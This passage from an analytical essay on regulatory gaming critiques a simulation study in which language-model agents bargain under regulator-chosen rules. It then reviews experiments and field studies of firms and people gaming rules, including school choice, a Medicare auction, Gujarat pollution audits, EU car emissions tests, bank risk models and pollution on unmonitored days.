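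It is also less surprising in some games than in others for Alice's and Bob's payoffs to move in opposite directions. When they agree quickly on how to split a sum of money, their payoffs add up to nearly the whole sum, so almost anything that helps one of them hurts the other. Similarly, when a negotiation ends in a sale, a change in price that helps one hurts the other. In persuasion, both players benefit when Alice sells a good product, so a shift that helps her and hurts Bob is more informative. It probably means she is selling him more bad products.

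The three conditions set no minimum size for the shift, so a release that moved each payoff by 0.001 would count as much as one that cost Bob a tenth of the money. The rates therefore measure how often the conditions are met, but not how much anyone lost.

### Possible releases and deliberate ones

Shapira and colleagues add each model to the market, rather than having a participant in the simulation decide to release it. They add the models in every possible order, including orders that never occurred in reality. In the bargaining example, the "new" model is Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, which joins a market that already contains its 2025 successor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

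The player who released the model also may not gain from it. Each event has one winner and one loser, so if either was equally likely to have released the model, the releaser would lose half the time. A player who foresaw that would not release the model.

On the other hand, a player who could choose which model to release would look for the one that helped her most. Suppose Alice has six unreleased models, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being a profitable Poisoned Apple. If the chances are independent, there is a 47% chance that she has at least one. The rate among deliberate releases could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among all possible releases.

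To use such a model deliberately, Alice would need to know the regulator's objective and how every available model performs against every other under rules the regulator has not yet adopted. An AI company with good test data might know a lot of this, but it releases models to sell them in thousands of markets, and a model's effect on the rules of one bargaining market would rarely determine whether the company releases it. If a company releases a model without considering that market, the regulator's loss is an accident. Shapira and colleagues leave the study of release decisions to future work and don't claim that the effect has occurred in any real market.

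All 13 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI companies have released several generations since. Newer models might bargain so similarly that a player's choice of model hardly matters, in which case new releases would rarely change the rules. They might also differ more than the old ones. The rates depend on how these 13 models played, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

They also depend on the circumstances in which the models played. In the GLEE paper, Shapira and colleagues warn that their averages are highly sensitive to the mix of configurations, and recommend choosing a new mix to suit each application. They also had 3,405 people play against the models. Depending on the game and the role, people did either better or worse than every model. A market in which some people bargain for themselves could therefore have quite different equilibria.

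### Noise in the payoffs

Each payoff in the simulation is an average over a small number of games. The 33,700 bargaining games cover 1,352 combinations (13 models as Alice, 13 as Bob and eight sets of rules), or about 25 games per combination. The same calculation gives about 16 for negotiation and 10 for persuasion.

A small change in the average score can easily change the regulator's choice. After the release in the bargaining example, the winning rules scored 0.990 and the next best scored 0.988. If one game in 25 ended in a 70–30 split instead of an even one, the average would fall by 0.0064, more than three times the gap.

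Near-ties of this kind are probably common. Across all the models in GLEE, the two fairest sets of bargaining rules both keep the costs of delay private and allow messages. One has 12 rounds and the other an unknown number. Their estimated effects on fairness are identical, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points either way. A regulator that switched from one to the other after a release might be responding only to chance.

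Chance also affects the conditions each pair of models plays under. Bargaining has 48 combinations of stakes and costs of delay, so a pair with only 25 games can't have played under all of them. One pair may have played mostly when delay was cheap and another when it was expensive. Shapira and colleagues say in the GLEE paper that this makes raw results not directly comparable, and they correct for it with a regression. The August version of the Poisoned Apple paper uses raw averages instead.

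Shapira and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals narrower than 2 percentage points for their main rates. But these intervals leave out the uncertainty in the payoffs and treat the thousands of releases as separate observations, although all the releases reuse the same few average payoffs. Any two of the 13 models appear together in 2,048 of the 8,178 possible sets, so a chance error in one average can affect thousands of comparisons.

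Random errors can produce all three conditions for an event, so they may have inflated the rates, but they may also have hidden some real events. This matters because the simulation's main contribution is its estimate of how often such events occur. A researcher could test how much these errors matter by repeatedly resampling the games behind each average and recalculating the rates. Another test would be to find the events in one half of the games and see how many recur in the other half.

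The claim that GLEE is independent also needs qualifying, because the Poisoned Apple paper's three authors all helped to build it. They published GLEE in 2024, so they are unlikely to have designed its games to produce this effect, but nobody outside the group has yet repeated the result on other data.

### What the revisions changed

An earlier version of the paper defined the effect as releasing a technology to force a fairness-maximising regulator into a change that benefits the releaser, rather than to use the technology. The August definition requires neither that purpose nor a benefit to the releaser. The broader definition suits a simulation in which nobody chooses what to release, but it also covers many cases that few people would call manipulation.

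The August version of the bargaining example keeps the earlier version's scores and payoffs but changes the rules attached to them. In the earlier version, the players never knew how many rounds they had, and the regulator disclosed the costs of delay and prohibited messages. In the August version, the players have 12 rounds and may always send messages, so the regulator's only change is to disclose the costs of delay. Across all the models in GLEE, this disclosure makes bargaining about 3.5 percentage points less fair on average. Disclosure was the fairest choice in this example only because of the five models available.

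The earlier version also described a different way of estimating payoffs, which added one number for the rules to another for the pair of models. Taken literally, this formula makes the Poisoned Apple effect impossible, so the earlier results can't have come from it. Under the formula, a change of rules adds the same amount to a player's payoff whichever models are used, so it never changes which model is best for that player. The players would then choose the same models under every set of rules, and the regulator would rank the rules in the same order whatever models existed.

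Raw averages avoid this problem because they allow the effect of the rules to differ between pairs of models, but they don't correct for the circumstances in which each pair played. A regression that allowed the effect to differ between pairs could also correct for those circumstances, though it would need to estimate many more numbers from the same games.

Shapira and colleagues now also state that they work out the regulator's score in each equilibrium before averaging. In the example of the two plug manufacturers, averaging their strategies first would give weight to mismatched plugs, which occur in neither equilibrium.

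### Giving the regulator the power to ban models

In the bargaining example, the regulator could have kept fairness at 1.000 by banning Gemini 1.5 Pro and leaving the old rules in place. But when Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban one model, both before and after each release, Poisoned Apple events became more common.

| Game and objective | No bans | One ban allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
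| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

The rate also rose in the other three combinations of game and objective. As Shapira and colleagues let the regulator ban more models, the rate often kept rising at first and then fell, because a regulator that can ban nearly every model can remove most threats. In the persuasion game with an efficiency objective, some events remained even when the regulator could ban almost every model.

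They attribute the increase to the larger number of choices. With seven models and up to four bans, a bargaining regulator compares 792 combinations of rules and bans instead of eight sets of rules, so its best choice is more likely to change after a release.

In an invented example, model A lowers the score of the regulator's favourite rules to 0.97. If the regulator can't ban any models, it switches to a second set of rules that scores 0.98. If it can ban one, it bans A and keeps its favourite rules, which then score 1.00.

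Suppose somebody releases model E, which spoils the regulator's favourite rules slightly more than A does. If the regulator can ban only one model, it cannot remove both A and E, so it falls back on the second set of rules, under which nobody uses either.

| Regulator | Score before the release | Score after the release | Change of rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans | 0.98 | 0.98 | No |
| One ban | 1.00 | 0.98 | Yes |

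Only the regulator with the power to ban changes its rules, so a Poisoned Apple event can occur only in its market. Yet its score is never lower than the other regulator's. It loses 0.02 only because the ban had earlier raised its score by 0.02.

The formula that Shapira and colleagues use to calculate the effect of bans shows that this holds more generally. Let best(S, N) be the highest score the regulator can reach when the models in S exist and it may ban up to N of them. It can either leave its last ban unused or remove some model s and carry on with one ban fewer:

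best(S, N) = max{ best(S, N − 1), maxₛ best(S without s, N − 1) }

After the release of a new model t, one possibility is to ban t itself. This leaves the regulator with the old set S and N − 1 bans, so:

best(S with t, N) ≥ best(S, N − 1)

With one ban, the regulator therefore scores at least as well after the release as it would have scored with no bans before the release. The release can lower its score by no more than the amount its last ban added before the release. Having a ban can't lower the regulator's score in any given situation, since it never has to use one.

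More events therefore need not mean more harm, at least by the regulator's own measure. A higher rate may not even mean more events, because the rate is a share of the releases that move payoffs in opposite directions, and a ban can prevent some releases from doing so. Suppose 100 releases move payoffs in opposite directions and 25 of them are Poisoned Apple events. If bans prevent 40 of the other 75 shifts, the rate rises from 25% to about 42%, though the number of events stays the same.

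The inequality doesn't measure Bob's losses, which could grow even as the regulator's score improves. It also assumes that bans cost nothing and that everyone obeys them. Determining whether bans make the problem worse would require comparing the size of Bob's and the regulator's losses with and without them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider the rules and the set of available models together, which is good advice whatever the result of that comparison.

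### When intervention raises welfare

Tennenholtz has also argued for intervention. In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that someone should mediate the choice of AI agents, because people who each choose the best agent for themselves can end up collectively worse off. They use "mediator" for anyone who can shape the rules, such as a regulator or the platform where the agents meet.

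In the main example, two parties send AI agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but shifts power toward the second party, and it costs money to run. In the only equilibrium, both parties use cheap models and the second party uses the tool.

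| Choice of agents | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models with the tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap models, tool banned (equilibrium) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| Expensive models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

The tool raises the second party's payoff by 0.05 and lowers the first party's by 0.72, so banning it raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47. If the first party paid the second 0.10 in return for accepting the ban, both would gain. Both would also do better than in the original equilibrium if they used expensive models without the tool. The ban doesn't achieve this, because the first party could then switch to a cheap model and get 4.84.

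This ban works well because the mediator knows all the payoffs and nobody releases another tool afterwards. It doesn't contradict the results on bans in the Poisoned Apple paper. A regulator with an extra ban always does at least as well as one without it, even if the release of new models then undoes part of the gain.

Payments are a gentler way to intervene. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two parties must each choose whether their agents will talk in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose ordinary language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are swapped. If they choose differently, each loses 2.

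The mediator promises to pay the first party 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second party doesn't. The first party now does best by choosing ordinary language whatever the second party does, so the second party chooses it too. The two parties understand each other, and the mediator never has to pay. Much like the Poisoned Apple, the promise changes what people choose without being used. But it works only if the first party believes the mediator would pay.

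This solution favours the first party. The mediator could instead toss a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both. Neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it, and each would get 4 on average. Without a mediator, in the only equilibrium where both choose at random, they would often choose different formats, and each would get less than 1 on average.

Madmon and Tennenholtz chose the numbers in their examples to show that a mediator can help, so the examples don't show how often one would. They accept that some markets correct themselves and that clumsy intervention can do more harm than good. Banning useful tools may hold back innovation or encourage people to get round the ban. A platform that controls access to its tools can enforce a ban, and one that already charges for their use can add payments. When people run open-source agents on their own computers,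 often nobody can do either.

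## Experiments with people and firms

In the simulated markets, language models played the games and a program chose the rules. Experimenters can test some of the same ideas on people by putting similar groups under different rules and comparing how the groups behave.

### Hiding ability from a planner

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested the ratchet effect in China with a game between firms and planners. They compared students with managers who had faced this situation in their jobs, and standard payments with payments five times as large. They also tested whether it mattered if the game was described openly in terms of planners and managers or presented without mentioning them.

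Play moved gradually towards an equilibrium in which able firms behave like less able ones, so the planner learns nothing from their output, but it never fully got there. Many able firms showed what they could do at first and learned to hide it later. Higher pay led to significantly more strategic play in the early rounds. Mentioning planners and managers made the managers who took part play more strategically but hardly affected the students.

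The managers' response suggests they recognised a familiar problem once somebody named it. Real firms always know they are dealing with a regulator, and they usually have far more at stake than participants in an experiment, so they may start holding back sooner than the students did. A regulator setting its first targets for a new industry could get fairly honest figures in the first year and much less honest ones later.

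Other experiments point to conditions that strengthen or weaken the ratchet effect. Briggs Depew, an economist at Louisiana State University, reports an experiment in which participants did real work for piece-rate pay. The effect re-emerged when workers could communicate, as firms in the same industry usually can. David Huffman of the University of Pittsburgh reports field and laboratory experiments in which complicated incentives led people to work harder than fully rational workers would have. They missed part of the incentive because it was complicated, which is less likely to happen to a firm with a regulatory affairs department.

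### Misreporting a favourite school

In *School choice*, Chen and Sönmez (2006) compared Boston's old school assignment rule with deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, two rules under which no pupil can gain by lying about their preferences. They recruited 432 students at the University of Michigan, in groups of 36. Each group competed for 36 places at seven imaginary schools, and each student had priority at one local school. Students knew how much money they would earn from a place at each school, but not how much anyone else would earn. Each student ranked the schools once, with no practice rounds.

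In half the sessions, most students wanted the same two small schools, and the payments ran from $16 for a first choice down to $2 for a last. In the other half, the payments were random, so students competed less for the same places. The last column below gives the share of students across both halves who ranked their local school higher than they valued it.

| Rule | Misreported, similar tastes | Misreported, random tastes | Moved local school up |
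|---|---|---|---|
| Boston's old rule | 86% | 72% | 67% |
| Top trading cycles | 50% | 57% | 31% |
| Deferred acceptance | 28% | 44% | 11% |

The first two columns slightly exaggerate the difference between the rules. Under Boston's rule, Chen and Sönmez usually counted a student as truthful only if the whole ranking was correct. Under the alternatives, they ignored everything ranked below the local school, because it could not affect the result. The last column avoids this problem and shows an even larger difference. Under Boston's rule, students mostly lied sensibly, by playing safe with a school where they had priority.

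As in Boston itself, the lies made the rule look better than it was. Under Boston's rule, 71% of students got the school they listed first, compared with 51% under deferred acceptance. But only 28% got the school they really liked best, compared with 35%. With 144 students under each rule, chance could explain the second gap.

About a third of students in the laboratory misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance and about half did under top trading cycles, though they could gain nothing by it. Hassidim reports in *Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* that applicants in a real market also misrepresented their preferences under a rule of this kind, even though they knew that nobody would publish their rankings and that the funding on offer had no conditions. Weaker applicants were more likely to do it, and in a laboratory experiment people misreported more when they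 expected to be less desirable. A regulator that adopts a strategy-proof rule therefore still has to persuade people that honesty is safe, especially those who expect to do badly.

Other experiments have repeated the comparison under different conditions. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, varied how much participants knew about one another and again found more manipulation under Boston's rule. People who knew less about the others were much more likely to tell the truth. When Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, gave everyone full information, top trading cycles produced more truth-telling than deferred acceptance, the reverse of the original 2006 result. The case against Boston's rule is much firmer than the ranking of its two alternatives. Featherstone and Niederle (2016) note that many experiments have confirmed that students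 misreport under it.

*Ex Ante Efficiency in School Choice Mechanisms* describes an exception, a symmetric setting in which truth-telling can be an equilibrium under Boston's rule. There, the rule can also give more efficient results than deferred acceptance, both in theory and in the laboratory. Whether a rule encourages lying depends partly on who has priority and what people want, so a test with one set of preferences can't show whether it would do so in every city.

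### An auction with free withdrawals

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, began using auctions to set prices for medical equipment after Congress required it to in 2003. The auctions were unusual in that the price was the median of the winning bids and winners could withdraw once they saw it. Merlob, Plott and Zhang (2012), in *The CMS Auction*, tested a simple version of the design with 56 students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of Maryland.

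In each round, 12 or 16 students acted as suppliers with one unit each to sell. Each supplier's cost was between 100 and 1,000, and the government wanted seven units. Under Medicare's rule, the seven lowest bids won and the fourth-lowest set the price. In the standard auction that Merlob and colleagues used for comparison, the seven lowest bids also won, but the eighth-lowest set the price and nobody could withdraw. A supplier in the standard auction does best to bid its true cost, because its own bid never sets the price it receives.

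Under Medicare's rule, a supplier can bid the minimum of 50 at no risk. It is likely to win, and can then sell if the price is high or withdraw if it isn't. But if four suppliers do this, the price is 50, which is below everyone's cost, so all seven winners withdraw and the government gets nothing.

Merlob and colleagues also tested each unusual feature without the other. In the table, efficiency measures how well the auction bought units from the cheapest suppliers.

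| Price set by | Can winners withdraw? | Rounds that filled demand | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth-lowest bid (standard) | No | 52 of 52 | 96% |
| Eighth-lowest bid | Yes | 9 of 24 | 88% |
| Median winning bid | No | All | 97% |
| Median winning bid (Medicare) | Yes | 3 of 138 | 25–54% |

About one in five Medicare rounds produced no units. Average prices in the Medicare sessions ranged from 33% to 70% of the competitive price, while prices in most standard rounds were within 5% of it. Banning withdrawals would have ensured supply, but the median rule would then have forced some suppliers to sell at a loss. Unlike the suppliers in the experiment, real companies could choose not to take part.

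Some students might have bid low out of spite, to ruin the price for the others. To check, Merlob and colleagues charged a fee of 50 to enter. The very low bids disappeared, which suggests that students had made them because bidding was free. The standard auction still did better than Medicare's when both charged the fee.

Each group played the standard auction first, but any habits the students carried from it into Medicare's are unlikely to explain the result, because the Medicare auction got worse with practice. When students at the California Institute of Technology played it a second time, the share of minimum bids rose from 12% to 26%.

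The experiment left out much of the real programme, in which companies bid to supply many units of many products. Cramton, Ellermeyer and Katzman report that many bidders in the actual Medicare auctions also made very low bids. But the pilot's results are hard to interpret, because Medicare could apparently adjust suppliers' offered quantities before calculating the price.

The failure is better evidence of design error than of manipulation. Medicare could have used the standard auction, and surely would have if it had foreseen the bidding. Economists had no complete theory of the median rule from which Medicare could have predicted the flaw, but four 90-minute sessions with students exposed it.

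### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Students in the school experiment earned an average of about $15. The stakes were much higher in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers worked with the pollution regulator to change the rules for real factories. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

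Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, about $900 per plant, compared with the $480 or so that plants paid under the old system.
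- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%.

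Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new ones. The difference therefore came largely from how the firms were hired, paid and checked, rather than from the reform replacing bad auditors with better ones.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because water pollution was lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap. If the top 1% of readings are capped, the gap shrinks to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

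The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Better information changed behaviour where plants already risked harsh penalties, and the board rarely imposed these on plants slightly over the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times.

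Because each plant in the reformed group got the whole package, the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the pay mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group received it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment. If the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, auditors would have to skimp on it.

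Under the old system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants, and the board could remove dishonest auditors from the register. These safeguards had not stopped false reports. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

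The evidence supports having someone other than the audited firm choose and pay the auditor, as long as somebody also checks the auditor's work. It supports annual random assignment less well in complicated industries, where an auditor may need a year to learn how a firm operates. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and brings benefits of $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the damage pollution does.

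Much of the false reporting was fraud by auditors, who invented readings. The regulator considered the audits useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the fraud didn't fool it. But, as in the model of soft capture, it lost the information a better audit would have provided. Plants benefited because the regulator often had no reliable evidence to act on.

### Taking discretion away from officials

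In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether restricting inspectors would work as well as restricting auditors had. Working with the same board in Gujarat, they doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants and required the board to assign the extra visits at random. The board's own engineers and scientists carried out the inspections but could not choose where the extra ones took place, according to J-PAL, a research network that supports field experiments.

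The plants that received the extra visits increased their compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the extra visits were poorly targeted. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. A random visit was much more likely than one the officials chose to reach a plant that the board had little reason to punish. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group.

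The 2018 paper estimates the value of discretion by combining the trial with a model of how officials choose plants to inspect and how plants respond. In the model, inspections that officials assign reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model because the trial did not compare extra random inspections with extra chosen ones. The trial's finding that random inspections had a weak effect is more direct evidence.

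Kang and Silveira use a model, but no experiment, to reach a similar conclusion about water pollution in California. Regulators there punished similar violations differently. Kang and Silveira find that most of this variation reflected differences in polluters' compliance costs, though it could be mistaken for favouritism. They estimate that removing regulators' discretion over penalties would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

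The two Gujarat trials differ in whose discretion they limited, which makes their results easier to reconcile. The audit reform stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, because they had picked lenient ones. In the inspection trial, officials lost some of the discretion they had used to find dirty plants. A rule that limits discretion is more likely to help when the person losing it has an interest in hiding the truth.

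Discretion still has a weakness, because the board had poor information about pollution, and officials who rely on such information will miss plants that look cleaner than they are. A plant that knows what attracts inspectors can try to look clean, but it can't avoid random visits that way. Those visits are therefore useful even if they do little to reduce pollution directly. A sensible regulator might let officials decide where to send most inspections and use some random ones to test its information.

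### What happens outside the experiment

The Gujarat trials provide the strongest causal evidence, because the researchers assigned real plants at random and the plants faced real penalties. The laboratory studies support narrower claims about how people respond to particular incentives. In the school and auction experiments, the experimenters fixed the rules in advance, so participants could game the rules but not influence which rules were chosen. Only the ratchet experiment let a planner respond to what firms did.

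None of these studies let participants lobby for a different rule. Gujarat's industry had already gone to court to get rid of the audit requirement, partly on the grounds that the board did not follow up on audits, and lost. But if a reform makes audits more accurate, plants that can no longer buy a favourable report have more reason to attack the system as a whole, so a permanent reform might face opposition that a two-year trial did not.

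Auditors' behaviour could also change over time. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who checked the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. But an auditor in a permanent scheme would have more future income to lose by cheating than one in a scheme due to end after two years. In the laboratory, strategic behaviour increased with practice in both the ratchet game and the Medicare auction. This gives some reason for pessimism, since firms usually have years to practise.

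## Gaming measured under rules in force

Researchers who run an experiment decide who faces which rule, but they have no such control when a rule already applies to everyone. Firms may also have distorted the official figures, so researchers need something else to compare those figures with to detect gaming.

Researchers can check an official figure by measuring the same thing independently, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings. A steady gap between the two measurements proves little, because instruments rarely agree perfectly, but a gap that opens once the official figure starts to matter is much stronger evidence of gaming. Researchers can also compare parties under different rules, such as two banks that lend to the same firm when only one of them benefits from rating it safe. That comparison fails if whatever put the banks under different rules also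 explains why their ratings differ. Finally, researchers can compare behaviour when the regulator is watching with behaviour when it isn't. This requires a monitoring schedule that nobody set in response to the behaviour, and a way to see what happens when the regulator isn't watching.

### Cars that use less fuel in the laboratory

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the new cars that each manufacturer sold. It passed the limit into law in 2009 and began enforcing it in 2012. No manufacturer met the limit in 2007, and if they had left their cars unchanged, their fines would have averaged €1,250 per car.

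The emissions figures came from a laboratory test in which a professional driver drove the car through a fixed series of speeds on a kind of treadmill. Manufacturers paid the laboratories. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified cars, and manufacturers removed side mirrors, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) compares the official ratings with the fuel cars used on the road. The data came from a Dutch company whose customers pay for fuel with a card and enter the car's mileage each time. The 2019 version of the paper uses 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers.

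Official average fuel consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres for models released in 2006 to less than 4 for those released in 2014. Consumption on the road fell much less, from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. The gap between the two grew from about 12% for the oldest models to almost 55%. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

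Drivers could have caused some of this. Most had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven carelessly. But that would widen the gap over time only if they became more careless, and Reynaert and Sallee can separate a car's release year from the year it was driven because the records cover the same models in different years. If people took less care in cars that are cheaper to run, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which use about 30% less fuel, but it didn't. Allowing for the car's age reduces the estimated rise from 41 percentage points to 34.

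Because the limit applied to every manufacturer at once, the evidence lacks an unregulated group for comparison. Still, the gap grew at all ten of the most common brands, and the spread between models hardly changed. That pattern fits an industry-wide practice better than cheating by a few manufacturers.

### Why car buyers may gain

Reynaert and Sallee argue that a false fuel-economy rating often benefits the person who buys the car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest compliance adds €1,000 to the price of a car and saves the buyer €600 in fuel, leaving the buyer €400 worse off. If the manufacturer instead games the test at no cost, the price and fuel use stay the same, so the buyer loses nothing.

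A buyer who believes the rating can mistakenly choose a car that costs more to run than expected. Manufacturers can also charge more for a car that looks economical. To compare these effects, Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 under a rule requiring a 5% cut in average emissions. In the simulation, manufacturers meet the rule entirely by gaming, and buyers believe every rating. The table gives the effect of gaming on buyers, in euros per household, compared with honest ratings under the same rule.

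| Rule, and how firms would comply honestly | Through prices | Through mistaken choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −7 | −17 | −24 |
| Limit, met by selling more efficient models | +232 | −17 | +215 |
| Limit, met with cheap fuel-saving technology | −358 | −17 | −375 |

Gaming hurts car buyers when carmakers have no limit to avoid. When there is a limit, gaming helps buyers if honest compliance would have pushed them into cars they like less, but hurts them badly if compliance would have given them technology that saves more than it costs.

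This seriously challenges the idea that gaming a rule must harm the people it affects. But buyers gain in the middle row largely because the simulated rule costs more than it is worth. Honest compliance raises the median price by €1,860, which would be justified only if avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide were worth €286, more than conventional estimates. Reynaert and Sallee accept that gaming a well-set limit can't benefit society as a whole.

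The figures also exclude climate effects. In the middle row, gaming makes average fuel consumption 6.3% higher than it would be under honest compliance. Since honest compliance would have cut consumption by 5%, the average car uses about 1% more fuel than it would with no limit. People also buy more cars because the ratings make them look cheap to run.

Competition makes honesty less profitable than gaming. In the simulation with a limit, a manufacturer that games alone raises its profits by 38%, and one that stays honest while all the others game loses 16%. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that manufacturers also felt safer because their competitors were gaming too, since a regulator can hardly order most new cars off the market. The banks in Farhi and Tirole's model also relied on many others doing the same, but a bank that gambled alone did not gain from it.

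A tax on fuel would have been harder to avoid, because a driver pays it on every litre, whatever the car's rating. The EU kept its limit and began phasing in a new laboratory test in 2017. The fuel-card records end in May 2015, so they can't show how far the new test narrowed the gap.

### Banks that grade their own borrowers

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Until 2007, German banks had to hold the same capital against every loan in a broad category, which made safe loans needlessly expensive. Basel II, an international standard, then let banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year and hold less capital against loans to safer borrowers. The aim was to make the banking system more stable by matching capital to risk.

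Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used loan records from Germany to check these estimates. Only the largest banks adopted the new approach, and supervisors approved their models for one group of loans at a time. So for several years, two large banks could lend to the same firm while the estimate affected capital at only one of them so far. Both banks were predicting the same event, so their estimates should have been similar.

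In the 2021 version of the paper, Behn and colleagues report that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. For a typical borrower, a difference of that size cuts the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

According to an earlier version of the paper by Behn and colleagues, the low estimates were also wrong, falling 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. That is a large error, since the median estimate was only 0.38%. If the rule had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more than they had to hold.

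The sample runs to 2012 and includes a recession, but bad luck doesn't seem to explain why the banks underestimated risk, because their estimates for loans still under the old approach showed no such bias. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests that they knew about the risk.

Comparing estimates for the same firm in the same year removes much of the bias that would arise if supervisors had approved the models for unusual groups of loans first. The pattern among loans already under the new approach also suggests that banks understated risk. The understatement was worst for firms that looked safest, where the formula gave the largest saving for a small change in the estimate. Banks short of capital also reported lower risk than other banks did for the same firm.

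Banks' estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new approach, so the bias is not evidence that bankers went back and lowered them. The bias was worse in loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. One possible explanation is that loan officers with doubts about a new borrower had less reason to record them once doing so would raise the bank's capital requirement. As in the multitask problem, they may have neglected the part of the job that the rule did not reward.

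Banks that adopted the new approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. Smaller banks, which couldn't afford the required systems, lost business to larger ones, whose failure can do more damage. But some of the extra lending may have been useful, and Behn and colleagues do not calculate whether the public gained or lost overall. Basel III, the next version of the standard, still let banks use their own models but added some corrections, including a floor on the total requirement for banks that do.

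### Pollution on monitored and unmonitored days

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. A county over the limit faces stricter rules for its factories, and its state can lose federal money for roads. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses readings from monitors that state and local agencies run to decide which counties comply. To save money, the EPA let many of these monitors operate only one day in six, on dates it published a year ahead.

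In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a satellite to study pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Zou matched its readings from 2001 to 2013 to 1,193 monitoring sites. Because the cycle lasts six days rather than seven, the monitored day falls equally often on every day of the week, and hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle.

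Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's particle level had been above the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean.

To test whether some unnoticed six-day pattern caused the difference, Zou looked for the same difference where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. There was none around monitors that ran every day, or around monitors that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites where the monitor closed, the difference disappeared afterwards, even though the six-day calendar continued.

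After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later. The monitor's readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was, so a county could avoid a clean-up that the law was meant to require.

Factories may not be mainly responsible, because they seldom have the previous month's readings and would have to coordinate with one another. Local governments have the readings and share the penalties. Zou found that their public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy on bad days, were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That effect accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole difference, but it does show that public officials responded to the schedule. Large differences were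 also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which usually run well below capacity and can easily move production by a day.

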